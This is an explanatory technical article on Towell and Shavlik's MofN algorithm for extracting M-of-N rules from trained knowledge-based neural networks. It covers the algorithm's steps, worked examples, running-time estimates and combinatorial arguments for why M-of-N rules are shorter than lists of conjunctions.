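# M-of-N Rule Extraction by Clustering and Eliminating Weights

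## Reading a trained network as rules, and why conjunctions were too many

M-of-N rule extraction is a machine-learning technique that rewrites a trained neural network as a list of if-then rules. A typical rule has the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold, conclude A". For example, a doctor might diagnose an illness when at least three of five symptoms are present. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin, published the technique in 1991 as NofM. Their 1993 paper, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, gave a fuller account and renamed it MofN.

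Towell and Shavlik were responding to a familiar complaint about neural networks. A network trained on examples often classifies new cases well, but its knowledge consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them why a given case ended up in one class rather than another. They compared a trained network to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery but left out the proof. Readable rules would let people judge whether to trust a network and transfer what it has learned to other systems, including non-neural ones.

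### Units that are nearly on or nearly off

A network consists of units joined by links. Input units hold the facts of a case, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie between them. A link passes the activation of one unit on to another and multiplies it by a number, the link's weight. The receiving unit adds up everything that arrives and compares the total with a number of its own, its bias. Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, write the calculation as two equations, to which the 1993 paper adds a slope parameter s:

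net input of unit i = sum over all incoming links j of (wᵢⱼ × aⱼ)

aᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (net input of unit i − biasᵢ)))

Here aⱼ is the activation of the sending unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the link from j to i, and s is normally 1. The second equation is the logistic activation function, an S-shaped curve. The activation is one half when the net input equals the bias. It approaches one when the net input is well above the bias and zero when the net input is well below, so the bias acts as a threshold.

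The equations allow a unit's activation to fall anywhere between zero and one, so Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit in a trained network has an activation close to one or close to zero. This assumption makes their form of rule extraction possible, because a unit that is always on or off can be treated as a statement that is true or false, and each link from it to a later unit delivers either its full weight or nothing. Extracting a rule then means finding which combinations of active links push the summed weights past the bias. The signs of the weights narrow the search. Because activations are never negative, a link with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on and so gives a condition that must be true, while a link with a negative weight can only help keep it off and so gives a condition that must be false.

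Experimenters can partly enforce the assumption by raising s, which steepens the curve. A net input 2 above the bias gives an activation of 0.88 when s is 1 and more than 0.9999 when s is 5. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) found that the assumption almost always held for units they had built from existing rules, even after training. It was less reliable for extra hidden units that started with random weights near zero, and for some of these they had to steepen the curve gradually during training.

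### Where hidden units get their names

A rule that switches a hidden unit on when two of three inputs are active is hard to understand unless the reader knows what the unit stands for. In an ordinary network, it stands for nothing in particular. Towell and Shavlik avoided this problem by working with networks built from rules. Their program KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) takes a domain theory, which is a set of approximately correct rules about some subject, and builds a network that initially gives the same answers as those rules.

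Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, illustrates the translation with three rules: *a* holds if *b* and *c* hold, *b* holds if *d*, *e* and *f* hold, and *c* holds if *f* and *g* hold. KBANN makes *a* the output unit, the intermediate conclusions *b* and *c* hidden units, and *d*, *e*, *f* and *g* input units. Heavily weighted links represent the dependencies in the rules. KBANN also connects another input, *h*, which no rule mentions, through links of negligible weight so that training can strengthen them if *h* matters.

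For a conjunctive rule, which requires all of its antecedents (conditions) to hold, KBANN typically puts a weight of 4 on the link from each positive antecedent and −4 on the link from each negated one. It sets the bias to 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of positive antecedents. For the rule "A if B, C, D and not E", the bias is 4 × 2.5 = 10. When B, C and D are on and E is off, the net input is 12 and the unit switches on. If any of the four conditions fails, the net input drops to 8 or less and the unit stays off. For a disjunction, where any one antecedent is enough, KBANN keeps the weights at 4 and sets the bias to 2, so that one active link exceeds it.

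Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, then corrects the theory by gradually adjusting the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors on a set of classified examples. After training, the hidden unit that began as b keeps that label, and an extracted rule can use it as its conclusion (its consequent). This works only if training leaves the meaning of b roughly intact, which is the method's other assumption.

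The evidence that units keep their meanings during training comes from people inspecting the trained networks they built. Towell and Shavlik wrote in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) that such inspection validated both assumptions. Two years later they wrote more cautiously that meanings were "usually quite stable", but that work by Sutton from 1986 suggested this might not hold in general. They explained that when the domain theory lacks a term the network needs, training adapts an existing unit to represent it, which can greatly change that unit's meaning. A rule extracted from such a unit may still correctly describe when the unit switches on, but it would have the wrong name, which would mislead the reader without affecting the network's classifications.

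### Searching for sufficient sets of links

Before MofN, the usual way to turn a unit into rules was to search for sets of incoming links sufficient to activate it. Saito and Nakano published such a method in 1988, and Fu published another in 1991. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a baseline. The simplest form of the search tries each link alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. A set is sufficient if its weights guarantee that the net input exceeds the bias whatever the other links do. Each sufficient set becomes a conjunctive rule, and at the end the algorithm deletes any rule that a more general one makes redundant.

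The version that Towell and Shavlik ran first searches for sets of positive links whose weights together exceed the bias. For each such set, it then searches for the smallest sets of negative links strong enough to cancel the surplus. The resulting rule requires at least one link in each cancelling set to be off.

Suppose a unit A has links of weight 4 from B, C and D, a link of weight −4 from E, and a bias of 6. B and C together supply 8, a surplus of 2. E can wipe that out, so the rule must be "B and C and not E". The pairs B, D and C, D work in the same way. B, C and D together supply 12, a surplus of 6 that E cannot cancel, so E drops out of the rule altogether. The result is four rules:

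- A if B, C and D
- A if B, C and not E
- A if B, D and not E
- A if C, D and not E

Towell and Shavlik use an example of this shape, in which B, C and D have the same weight and E has its negative. The simple form of the search initially finds five rules for it. The extra rule requires all four conditions and is removed as redundant.

The search is trivial with four links, but a unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 links give more than a million. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik judged the full search impossible to carry out, though in principle it would reproduce the network's behaviour. Practical versions all limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and still extracted over 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 output units. A limit on rule length also works badly when the subject needs long rules. In one of Towell and Shavlik's problems,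 even the lowest safe limit could have required the search to consider more than 100,000 sets. They instead capped the number of sets SUBSET could collect at each unit, and accepted that the rules would match the network less closely.

A faster computer would speed up the search but would not reduce the number of rules. Shavlik points out that with methods of this type, the number of rules needed to describe a single unit can grow exponentially with the number of weights. On Towell and Shavlik's DNA problems, SUBSET returned hundreds of rules even with the caps in place. It matters for later comparisons that SUBSET is their own program, run under limits they chose, and that they themselves called it a "straw man". They added, fairly, that subset algorithms were the published state of the art at the time.

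### One rule in place of four

The four rules above have something in common that none of them shows when read alone. Each picks three conditions from the same list of four, and between them they cover every way of doing so. A single rule covers the same ground:

A if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}

This is an M-of-N rule with M = 3 and N = 4. It is shorter and shows that the four conditions are interchangeable, which readers would otherwise have to work out by comparing the conjunctions.

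The same four links can produce other rules of the family, depending only on the bias.

| Bias of A | M-of-N rule | Conjunctive rules needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 of {B, C, D, not E} | 1 |
| 6 | 3 of {B, C, D, not E} | 4 |
| 2 | 2 of {B, C, D, not E} | 6 |
| −2 | 1 of {B, C, D, not E} | 4 |

The top row is the conjunction that KBANN would build, since M equals N and every condition must hold. The bottom row is a disjunction, because M is 1 and any one condition is enough. Towell and Shavlik conclude that a method restricted to M-of-N rules loses no generality, since conjunctions and disjunctions are both special cases.

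In the formula behind the table, every link has weight p or −p, k of the N conditions are negated, and a bias of p × (M − k − ½) makes the unit compute "at least M of N". *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* uses the same setting with the sign reversed, because there the bias is added to the sum. KBANN's settings for conjunctions and disjunctions are the cases M = N and M = 1. Training can move a unit away from either case just by shifting its bias, so that a strict conjunction comes to tolerate a missing condition. A list of conjunctions is a clumsy way to represent this small change, because it needs a separate rule for each condition that could be missing.

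Towell and Shavlik say that they came to the idea by noticing such patterns in SUBSET's output. For example, one set of rules from a DNA network contains three rules for the same conclusion. Each requires a different pair of the same three hidden units, so together they amount to "2 of 3". In 1991, Towell and colleagues also gave another source for the idea, a comparison by Fisher and McKusick (1989) of backpropagation with ID3, a program that learns decision trees. Those experiments had indicated that neural networks are good at learning M-of-N concepts. This is unsurprising given the arithmetic of a unit, but it suggested that trained networks would contain such concepts to extract.

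Support also came from work on decision trees, which classify a case through a sequence of tests. Murphy and Pazzani (1991), in *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms*, let a tree use M-of-N tests at its branching points. Their program, ID2-of-3, starts with the most informative condition and tries to improve it by adding others, each of which raises either N alone or both M and N (slide *ID-2-of-3 (Murphy & Pazzani, 1991)*). In a comparison with plain ID3 on 13 datasets over 50 trials, ID2-of-3 scored higher on 12 datasets, though several of the gains were tiny (slide *ID2-of-3 Results*). The score rose from 85.5 to 94.6 on tic-tac-toe positions, and from 75.6 to 79.7 on one of the DNA problems that Towell and Shavlik also studied. These results are not direct evidence about what a network has learned, because they come from trees, but they suggest that many classification problems have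 an M-of-N shape to begin with.

Biologists' own rules sometimes take the M-of-N form too. In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik drew a domain theory from a textbook account of gene structure. One of its conditions holds when 6 of 10 listed positions contain certain letters of the DNA alphabet. Writing this condition as conjunctions would take 210 rules.

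### Accuracy and fidelity

A short rule is of little use if it doesn't describe the network it was extracted from. Towell and Shavlik judge extracted rules by their accuracy and fidelity. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the rules, or the network, give the correct answer, and it matters most on examples held back from training. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.

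Rules can be as accurate as the network they were extracted from and still have imperfect fidelity to it. Suppose the network and the rules each answer 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. If both fail on the same ten cases, fidelity is 100%. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on twenty cases, and fidelity is 80%. Such disagreement may not matter to someone who only wants a good classifier, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what the network learned, because the rules would misdescribe it in one case out of five.

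It is hard to extract rules that match a network exactly, because the rules leave out links with small weights. Each of these links contributes little, but together they can determine whether a unit's total input exceeds its bias. A rule can therefore fire when the unit is off, or fail to fire when it is on. According to Towell and Shavlik, only copying the unit link by link can limit the kinds of difference that arise, and a complete copy would be as unreadable as the network itself.

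## How the MofN algorithm turns a unit into a rule

The unit A in the earlier example had four links of exactly equal strength, so one M-of-N rule could describe it completely. Trained units rarely have such equal links, because backpropagation adjusts each weight separately and links that began equal end up only similar. MofN makes them equal again. Towell and Shavlik reasoned that a unit's antecedents fall into equivalence classes, groups in which every member counts the same. Only the number of active links within a group matters, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify which ones are active.

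MofN takes a trained network and its training examples and produces one rule, or sometimes several, for each hidden and output unit. It has six steps: cluster the links, average their weights, eliminate unimportant clusters, retrain the biases, write out a rule, and simplify the rule. Towell and Shavlik illustrated these steps in 1991 and 1993 with a unit Z that has a bias of 10.9 and seven incoming links, from A to G. Of the three strong links, from A, C and F, one has a weight of 6.2 and two have 6.0. Of the four weak links, from B, D, E and G, two have a weight of 1.0 and two have 1.2.

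The algorithm's change of name from NofM to MofN can confuse readers of the original papers. In 1991 the rules had the form "N of these M antecedents", where N was the number required and M the length of the list. In 1993 Towell and Shavlik swapped the letters, which matched the usual phrase "M of N", and renamed the algorithm accordingly. They gave no reason, and a chart in their 1991 paper already has the label "MofN". Craven and Shavlik (1993) still called the algorithm NofM in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*.

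### Making similar weights equal

The first step clusters a unit's incoming links by weight, using the join algorithm, a standard method from Hartigan's 1975 book on clustering. Each link starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are closer than 0.25. In unit Z, links with identical weights merge first. The link with weight 6.2 then joins the pair at 6.0, and the pair at 1.0 joins the pair at 1.2, since both gaps are 0.2. Merging stops there because the two remaining clusters are about 5 apart.

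The user can change the distance of 0.25. It is one sixteenth of 4, the starting weight that KBANN gives to a rule's antecedents, so MofN treats links as interchangeable only when their weights are quite similar. A larger distance would give fewer clusters and simpler rules, but move the weights further from their trained values.

MofN does not fix the number of clusters in advance. The connectionist scientist game, a similar method that McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky published in 1991, assumes only two groups of links, one with a large positive weight and one with a weight of zero. Towell and Shavlik thought this assumption was useful for many problems because it narrows the search considerably, but that it might be too restrictive for real data.

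The second step gives every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight. The three strong links into Z average 6.07, which Towell and Shavlik round to 6.1, and the four weak ones average 1.1. No weight changes by more than about 0.13. Z still has all seven links, but only two different weights. Links with weights of 4 and −4 can never be in the same cluster, so conditions that must be true stay separate from conditions that must be false. Weights just above and just below zero can merge, but their average is so small that the next step will probably eliminate the cluster.

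### Testing whether a cluster matters

In the third step, MofN deletes clusters that do not affect whether the unit is on or off. These clusters usually have low weights and few members. MofN finds them with two tests, one exact and one heuristic.

The exact test calculates the most that a cluster can add to the unit's net input and compares this with the levels that the other clusters can reach. MofN removes the cluster if it can never move the total from one side of the bias to the other. In Z, the weak cluster can add from 0 to 4.4, and the strong cluster can supply four levels.

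| Active links among A, C and F | Net input with no weak links active | Net input with all four weak links active | State of Z (bias 10.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off in both cases |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off in both cases |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on in both cases |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on in both cases |

The second row comes closest to 10.9, with one strong link and all four weak ones adding up to 10.5. MofN can therefore delete the weak links without changing when Z is on. The same is true with the original weights, where the strongest single link plus all the weak ones gives 10.6, and the two weakest of the strong links give 12.0. Z is in the same state before and after the first three steps for all 128 combinations of its seven inputs.

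In 1991 Towell and Shavlik justified deleting the weak links by saying that no combination of them could push the total past the bias. Taken literally, that reason is not enough. If the bias were 10.4, the weak links alone would fall far short of it, but together with one strong link they would exceed it and switch the unit on. Under the exact test, the algorithm would then have to keep them.

It would have to keep them even if that combination of inputs never occurred in practice. The heuristic test is less cautious because it considers only the training examples. MofN runs each example through the clustered network and sets the input from each cluster to zero in turn. It keeps any cluster that makes a difference on at least one example and deletes the rest. With the bias at 10.4, MofN would keep the weak cluster only if some training example had exactly one of A, C and F active together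 with all of B, D, E and G. Towell and Shavlik noted in 1991 that MofN relies on the heuristic test more often than on the weights alone to make this decision.

Towell and Shavlik's 1991 and 1993 accounts give different tests for whether MofN can delete a cluster. The 1991 test is whether the network still classifies the example correctly without the cluster, while the 1993 test is whether the unit receiving the cluster's signal changes its state. Suppose that silencing a cluster switches off a hidden unit, but the network's answer stays the same because another hidden unit compensates. MofN could delete the cluster under the 1991 test but would keep it under the 1993 test. The tests also differ on examples that the network gets wrong. Such an example can't justify keeping a cluster under the 1991 test, because there is no correct classification to preserve, but it can under the 1993 test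 if removing the cluster changes the unit's state. The later version should therefore preserve more of the network's behavior, including its errors. It is unclear whether the program itself changed, because in 1993 Towell and Shavlik still introduced the test as a check on whether a cluster is ever needed for a correct classification.

Neither account covers clusters that can substitute for each other. For example, a unit might have a bias of 5 and two clusters, each a single link with a weight above 5, with both links always active together in the training examples. Silencing either cluster leaves the unit on, so a test that restores each cluster before trying the next would mark neither as necessary, and deleting both would leave the unit with no inputs. An implementation could avoid this by removing a cluster as soon as it fails the test and checking the others without it, but Towell and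 Shavlik do not say whether theirs did.

### Retraining the biases

Averaging and elimination can change when a unit is on, and Towell and Shavlik warn that the altered network may make significantly more errors than it did after training. Suppose MofN deletes a cluster that usually added about 3 to a unit's net input. The unit's bias is still set for the old net input, so the unit will switch on too rarely. Lowering the bias by about 3 would correct most of this.

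The fourth step makes such corrections by rerunning backpropagation with all the link weights frozen, so that only the biases can change. If the weights could change too, those in each cluster would diverge, which would undo the first two steps.

When only one cluster is left, M is the smallest number of active links whose combined weight exceeds the bias. For Z, one link supplies 6.1 and two supply 12.2, so a bias of 10.9 makes M equal to 2. Any bias of at least 6.1 but less than 12.2 would give the same rule. Retraining changes the final rule for a unit like Z only if it moves the bias past a multiple of 6.1. Retraining is unnecessary in the published example because the earlier steps did not alter the unit's behaviour.

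During this step, Towell and Shavlik also raise the slope s of the activation function from 1 to at least 5. When two strong links are active, Z has an activation of only 0.79 at a slope of 1, a poor match for "true", but 0.998 at a slope of 5. In 1991 they wrote that the whole step was meant to make the network fit the assumption that its units are either on or off.

Backpropagation corrects the biases by comparing the network's outputs with the correct outputs for the training examples. It does not compare the altered network with the original one, so retraining can make the rules more accurate while making them a less faithful description of the original network.

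### Writing the rule and removing its weights

The fifth step turns each unit into a weighted-sum rule by copying out its remaining weights and its bias. For Z the result is:

Z if 6.1 × (number true of {A, C, F}) > 10.9

As long as every unit is fully on or off, the rules produced by this step are exactly equivalent to the altered network, so any difference from the original network comes from the earlier steps. The rules are already much simpler than the network, since each has fewer antecedents and only a few different weights. In his doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, Towell (1991) reported that extraction also reduced the number of hidden units.

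The sixth step tries to remove the weights and the threshold. MofN scans the rule for the combinations of true antecedents that exceed the threshold and writes these out as M-of-N rules. For Z, two true antecedents are enough and one is not, so the rule becomes:

Z if at least 2 of {A, C, F}

Simplification is harder when more than one cluster survives. Towell and Shavlik give this example, for an unrelated unit A:

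A if 5.1 × (number true of {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (number true of {X, Y, Z}) > 10.0

The rule can be simplified by finding, for each possible count in the first group, how many members of the second group the unit still needs.

| Number true of {B, C, D, E} | Number needed from {X, Y, Z} | Weighted sum | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10.5 | A if X, Y and Z |
| 1 | 2 | 12.1 | A if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z} |
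| 2 | 0 | 10.2 | A if 2 of {B, C, D, E} |

Three or four true antecedents in the first group also satisfy the last rule, so the table is complete. Together, the three rules give the same result as the weighted sum in every case, without any multiplication. Expressing the same unit as conjunctions would take 19 rules: six pairs from the first group, twelve mixed combinations, and X, Y and Z together.

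Several simple rules can be harder to understand than a single complicated one, so Towell and Shavlik limit this splitting to five rules. If removing the weights would take more than five, MofN leaves the weighted-sum rule as it is.

Towell and colleagues were stricter in 1991, when they left a rule in weighted form if the scan found several combinations of clusters. They gave the example of a unit with a bias of 10, three links averaging 6.1 and four weaker links to which they assigned a weight of 3.2, and printed the result as a weighted sum. Under the 1993 limit, this rule would split into three of the same shape as those in the table: two of the strong links, one strong link and two weak ones, or all four weak ones.

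With two clusters, the number of rules can never exceed the size of the smaller cluster plus one, because each rule corresponds to a different count in that cluster. The limit of five therefore matters only when both clusters have at least five links, or when there are three or more clusters. With three or more clusters, the limit can keep MofN from finding a very simple rule. For example, a unit might have a bias of 15 and nine links in three clusters of three, with weights of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6. Any four active links exceed the bias and no three do, so the unit computes "at least 4 of 9". But the clusters are 0.3 apart and do not merge. Going through the counts cluster by cluster, as in the published example, gives twelve separate rules, so MofN would keep the weighted sum. To find the short rule, it would have to check whether the differences between the clusters mattered, and Towell and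 Shavlik describe no such check.

### Why the search stays manageable

MofN avoids most of SUBSET's search by counting active links within each cluster. A cluster of k links has only k + 1 distinguishable states, from no links active to all of them. Z has 128 combinations of active links, but only 4 × 5 = 20 combinations of counts after averaging.

Towell and Shavlik estimate the running time from the number of units (u), the average number of links into a unit (l), and the number of training examples (n). Clustering takes time proportional to u × l² and elimination to n × u × l. Averaging, writing and simplifying the rules each take time proportional to u × l. For a unit with 200 links, l² is 40,000, whereas the number of subsets of its links is greater than 10⁶⁰.

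They could not analyse retraining the biases in the same way, because it uses backpropagation, whose running time has no exact formula. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that training usually takes time proportional to (u × l)³. Retraining should be much quicker than the original training, because the network usually has less than a tenth of its links left and only the biases can change. They describe MofN as approximately cubic in the number of links per unit and SUBSET as exponential. The cubic figure presumably comes from Hinton's estimate, since no other step takes more than quadratic time.

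These figures depend on the links forming few clusters. The estimate for elimination includes the number of training examples, so it evidently describes the heuristic test. The exact test has to check combinations of counts, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that it closely resembles SUBSET. Twenty links give 21 possible counts in one cluster and 1,296 combinations in four clusters of five. If no two links are similar enough to merge, there are more than a million combinations, the same number SUBSET would have to check. MofN is fast on networks whose weights are clustered, as the weights of knowledge-based networks are initially.

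### Training a network so that the method works

Training tends to leave the weights of a knowledge-based network in loose clusters. To make extraction easier, Towell and Shavlik trained their networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Hinton had suggested this as a way to make networks more interpretable. They updated the weights after every training example with a decay factor of 0.99999, so a weight that received no other adjustment would lose about 10% of its size over 10,000 updates and about 63% over 100,000.

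Decay helps MofN by pulling the weights of unneeded links towards zero, where they form a weak cluster that the third step can delete. It can also make the weights of useful links more alike. If two links into a unit always carry the same signal, backpropagation corrects their weights equally, so decay shrinks the difference between them with every update while the corrections maintain their combined strength.

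Towell and Shavlik also replaced the usual squared-error measure with cross-entropy, another way of scoring the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. They said only that, in their experience, it coped better with the kind of errors that knowledge-based networks make. The mathematics suggests why. For an output unit with activation a and correct answer t, the two measures produce correction signals of different sizes:

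squared error: (a − t) × a × (1 − a)

cross-entropy: a − t

The factor a × (1 − a) is close to zero whenever the unit is almost fully on or off. A KBANN unit built from a conjunctive rule starts out this way for most inputs. If its net input is 6 below its bias, its activation is about 0.0025. If the correct answer is 1, cross-entropy then gives a correction about 400 times as large as squared error does. A wrong rule in the domain theory produces this kind of mistake, and the network would be slow to unlearn it with squared error.

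Training stopped when the network's outputs for all the training examples were within 0.20 of the correct values, after 500 passes through the examples, or after five passes without improvement. None of these conditions directly requires the hidden units to be close to zero or one, so MofN still relies on the units having started close to those values and on the steeper slope in the fourth step.

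Hidden units that do not come from a domain theory need more preparation. Towell and colleagues added some to a DNA network and found that the extracted rules were full of double negatives. Because these units start with random weights near zero, training may give a unit the meaning "X is absent" and then connect it to the next unit through a negative link. The extracted rules would be "H if not X" and "A if not H", which together mean that A holds if X does. Before extraction, they therefore inverted every added unit with a negative bias by reversing the signs of its bias and of all its incoming and outgoing links. They also adjusted the biases of the units that received its signal. If the original link to a receiving unit had weight w, that unit's bias has to fall by w to keep its behaviour the same. The two rules then become "H if X" and "A if H".

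None of these measures guarantees tight clusters. In 1991, Towell and Shavlik limited the method to knowledge-based networks because networks with random starting weights violated its assumptions. Craven and Shavlik later tried to remove this restriction with soft weight-sharing, which pulls the weights into clusters during training.

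## Mathematical evidence on why M-of-N rules are shorter

An M-of-N rule describes exactly the same behaviour as the conjunctive rules it replaces, so arithmetic alone can show how much shorter it is. Suppose a condition holds when at least M of N antecedents are true, and the antecedents are independent, meaning that every combination of true and false can occur. A list of conjunctive rules for this condition needs exactly "N choose M" rules, the number of ways of picking M things out of N:

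C(N, M) = N! / (M! × (N − M)!)

### Why the list cannot be any shorter

One conjunctive rule for each set of M antecedents, or C(N, M) rules in total, is enough to replace an M-of-N rule. Each rule fires when all M of its antecedents are true, so at least one fires whenever M or more of the N antecedents are true, and none fires otherwise.

A list of fewer than C(N, M) rules would fail because each set of M antecedents needs its own rule. If the members of one such set S are true and all other antecedents are false, the M-of-N condition holds, so some rule on the list must fire. That rule can require only members of S to be true. It must require all of them, because if it left one out, that antecedent could become false and the rule would wrongly fire with only M − 1 antecedents true. The antecedents the rule requires to be true are therefore exactly the members of S, so a different set needs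 a different rule. The argument also holds if the rules contain negated conditions such as "not D".

| M-of-N rule | Conjunctive rules needed | Conditions in all those rules together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 of 9 | 126 | 630 |
| 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 1,847,560 |

The saving is greatest when M is about half of N, where each extra antecedent roughly doubles the number of conjunctions. It is much smaller when M is close to 1 or N. With 20 antecedents, "2 of 20" takes 190 conjunctions, "19 of 20" takes 20, and "20 of 20" is a single conjunction.

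"At least M of N" can also be written as a list of clauses that must all hold, each satisfied by any one of its conditions, but this takes as many conditions in total as a list of conjunctions, any one of which is enough. Ghosh, Malioutov and Meel, in *Classification Rules in Relaxed Logical Form*, cite a 1994 theorem that the first form takes C(N, N − M + 1) clauses of N − M + 1 conditions each. For "2 of 20", this means 20 clauses of 19 conditions instead of 190 rules of two, and both versions contain 380 conditions. In general, both totals equal N × C(N − 1, M − 1).

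An M-of-N rule replaces fewer conjunctions when some of its antecedents exclude one another. In one of Towell and Shavlik's DNA networks, each of 57 positions has four input units, one per letter, and only one of the four can be on. A rule that requires two of "position 5 is A", "position 5 is T" and "position 9 is G" therefore replaces two conjunctions rather than three, because position 5 cannot hold both letters.

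The proof extends to any unit once its rules require the right sign for each link. The unit needs one conjunctive rule for each minimal sufficient set, which is a set of conditions that switches the unit on but would not if any condition were removed. None of the 19 conjunctions counted earlier for the unit with weights of 5.1 and 3.5 is redundant, because removing any condition from any of them leaves a total weight of at most 8.6, below the bias of 10.0.

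A search with a cap on its output will not find the whole list of conjunctions. Towell and Shavlik printed 12 conjunctions that SUBSET had extracted for one conclusion in a DNA network, with the caps set deliberately low, and observed that they approximated a 3-of-7 concept. Expressing that concept exactly would take 35 conjunctions if the antecedents were independent.

All these comparisons count "at least M of" as a single step. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) instead measures a rule's complexity by the length of its shortest equivalent list of conjunctions, M × C(N, M), then takes the logarithm and rescales it. Before that adjustment, a 3-of-4 rule scores 12 and a 5-of-13 rule scores 6,435. On this measure, an M-of-N rule is no simpler than the conjunctions it replaces, so it is simpler only for a reader who can count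 true conditions without listing the combinations.

### Why counting is enough

M-of-N rules are shorter because a unit adds its inputs. When N links have equal weight, as in a single MofN cluster, they can produce only N + 1 different totals. A conjunctive rule specifies particular antecedents rather than a total, so a list of such rules has to include every combination of M antecedents. An M-of-N rule specifies the total directly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that an M-of-N rule is itself a simple unit, with weights of zero or one and a threshold of M.

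Links with negative weights fit the same scheme. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) gives the example of a unit that is on when 3x₁ − 5x₂ + 6x₃ is at least 5. Replacing x₂ with "not x₂" reverses the sign of its weight and raises the threshold by 5, so the condition becomes 6x₃ + 5(not x₂) + 3x₁ ≥ 10. This is why "not E" could appear in a list with B, C and D.

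The weights do not have to be equal, or even close. Liu and colleagues show that a unit with positive weights computes "at least M of N" whenever two sums fall on the right sides of the threshold:

- the M smallest weights together reach the threshold
- the M − 1 largest weights together do not

If the M weakest links are enough to switch a unit on, any M links are. If the M − 1 strongest links can't switch it on, no set of M − 1 or fewer links can. In one of the paper's examples, the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the unit switches on when the sum reaches 0.8. The paper's algorithm returns "2 of 5", while an earlier algorithm by Tsukimoto returns ten conjunctions.

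The same test would help MofN with the nine-link unit described earlier, whose weights of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6 formed three separate clusters. Its four smallest weights add up to 16.3, which is above the bias of 15, and its three largest add up to 13.8, which is below it. These two sums are enough to find the rule "4 of 9", whereas going through the clusters gave twelve rules and a list of conjunctions would have 126.

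However, an irrelevant link can make the test fail. Liu and colleagues describe a unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. It computes "3 of the first 6", but the test fails because it includes the seventh link, and their algorithm produces a long nested formula instead. MofN's elimination step would remove this link, since two strong links supply at most 23 and three supply at least 30, so a weight of 1 can never change the result. The two methods complement each other here, because elimination removes irrelevant links and the test can then detect counting rules that clustering by weight can miss.

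### Units that offer little to save

Consider a unit with links from P, Q, R and S, whose weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. These weights form no clusters, and each of the 16 combinations of inputs gives a different total. With a bias of 4.5, P is enough alone. Without P, the unit needs Q together with R or S. The conjunctive rules are:

- on if P
- on if Q and R
- on if Q and S

The M-of-N version combines the last two as "Q and 1 of {R, S}", which saves only one rule because the list of conjunctions was already short. When each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, the inputs can be checked one at a time, from the largest weight down, so the unit never needs more conjunctions than it has links (at most 20 for 20 links).

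Liu and colleagues call functions like this nested canalyzing and extract them with a quick algorithm. It takes the link with the largest weight. If that link alone reaches the threshold, the algorithm writes "this input, or" and continues with the remaining links. If the remaining links cannot reach the threshold without it, the algorithm writes "this input, and" and continues with a lower threshold. If neither is true, the unit's function is not nested canalyzing. For the unit above, the algorithm produces "P or (Q and (R or S))", in which each input appears once.

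Many units compute functions that are neither nested in this way nor simple counting rules. *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* counts 2k × 3^(k − 1) M-of-N expressions for k inputs, including negated ones, or about 46 billion for 20 inputs. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of 2^(k(k − 1)/2) for the number of functions that a threshold unit with k inputs can compute, which is more than 10⁵⁷ for 20 inputs. They also show that at most k! × 5ᵏ functions are nested canalyzing, or about 2 × 10³² for 20 inputs. Only a negligible share of the functions a unit could compute can therefore be written as a single short rule of either form.

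The comparison doesn't measure how often such rules occur in practice, because training does not pick functions at random. Knowledge-based networks start with equal weights on the antecedents of each rule, which makes a counting rule far more likely than these totals suggest. But the comparison does show why MofN must be able to write several rules for one unit or leave a rule in weighted form.

### Counting with named intermediate terms

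The exponential saving also depends on comparing M-of-N rules with a flat list, in which every rule goes straight from the antecedents to the conclusion. Rules with only one or two conditions can count just as well if they may define terms of their own. Let T(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i antecedents are true". Two rules define it:

- T(i, j) if T(i − 1, j)
- T(i, j) if T(i − 1, j − 1) and antecedent i

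The first rule covers cases where the earlier antecedents are already enough. The second covers cases where they supply j − 1 and the new antecedent supplies one more. T(i, 0) is always true, and T(i, j) is always false when j is greater than i. For "2 of {A, B, C}" the full list is:

- T(1, 1) if A
- T(2, 1) if T(1, 1)
- T(2, 1) if B
- T(2, 2) if T(1, 1) and B
- T(3, 2) if T(2, 2)
- T(3, 2) if T(2, 1) and C

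The last term, T(3, 2), is the original condition. In general, the scheme needs M × (N − M + 1) terms and at most two rules for each. Leaving out the rules that could never fire gives a total of 2M(N − M + 1) − M rules.

| M-of-N rule | Flat conjunctive rules | Rules with intermediate terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 126 | 45 |
| 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 210 |

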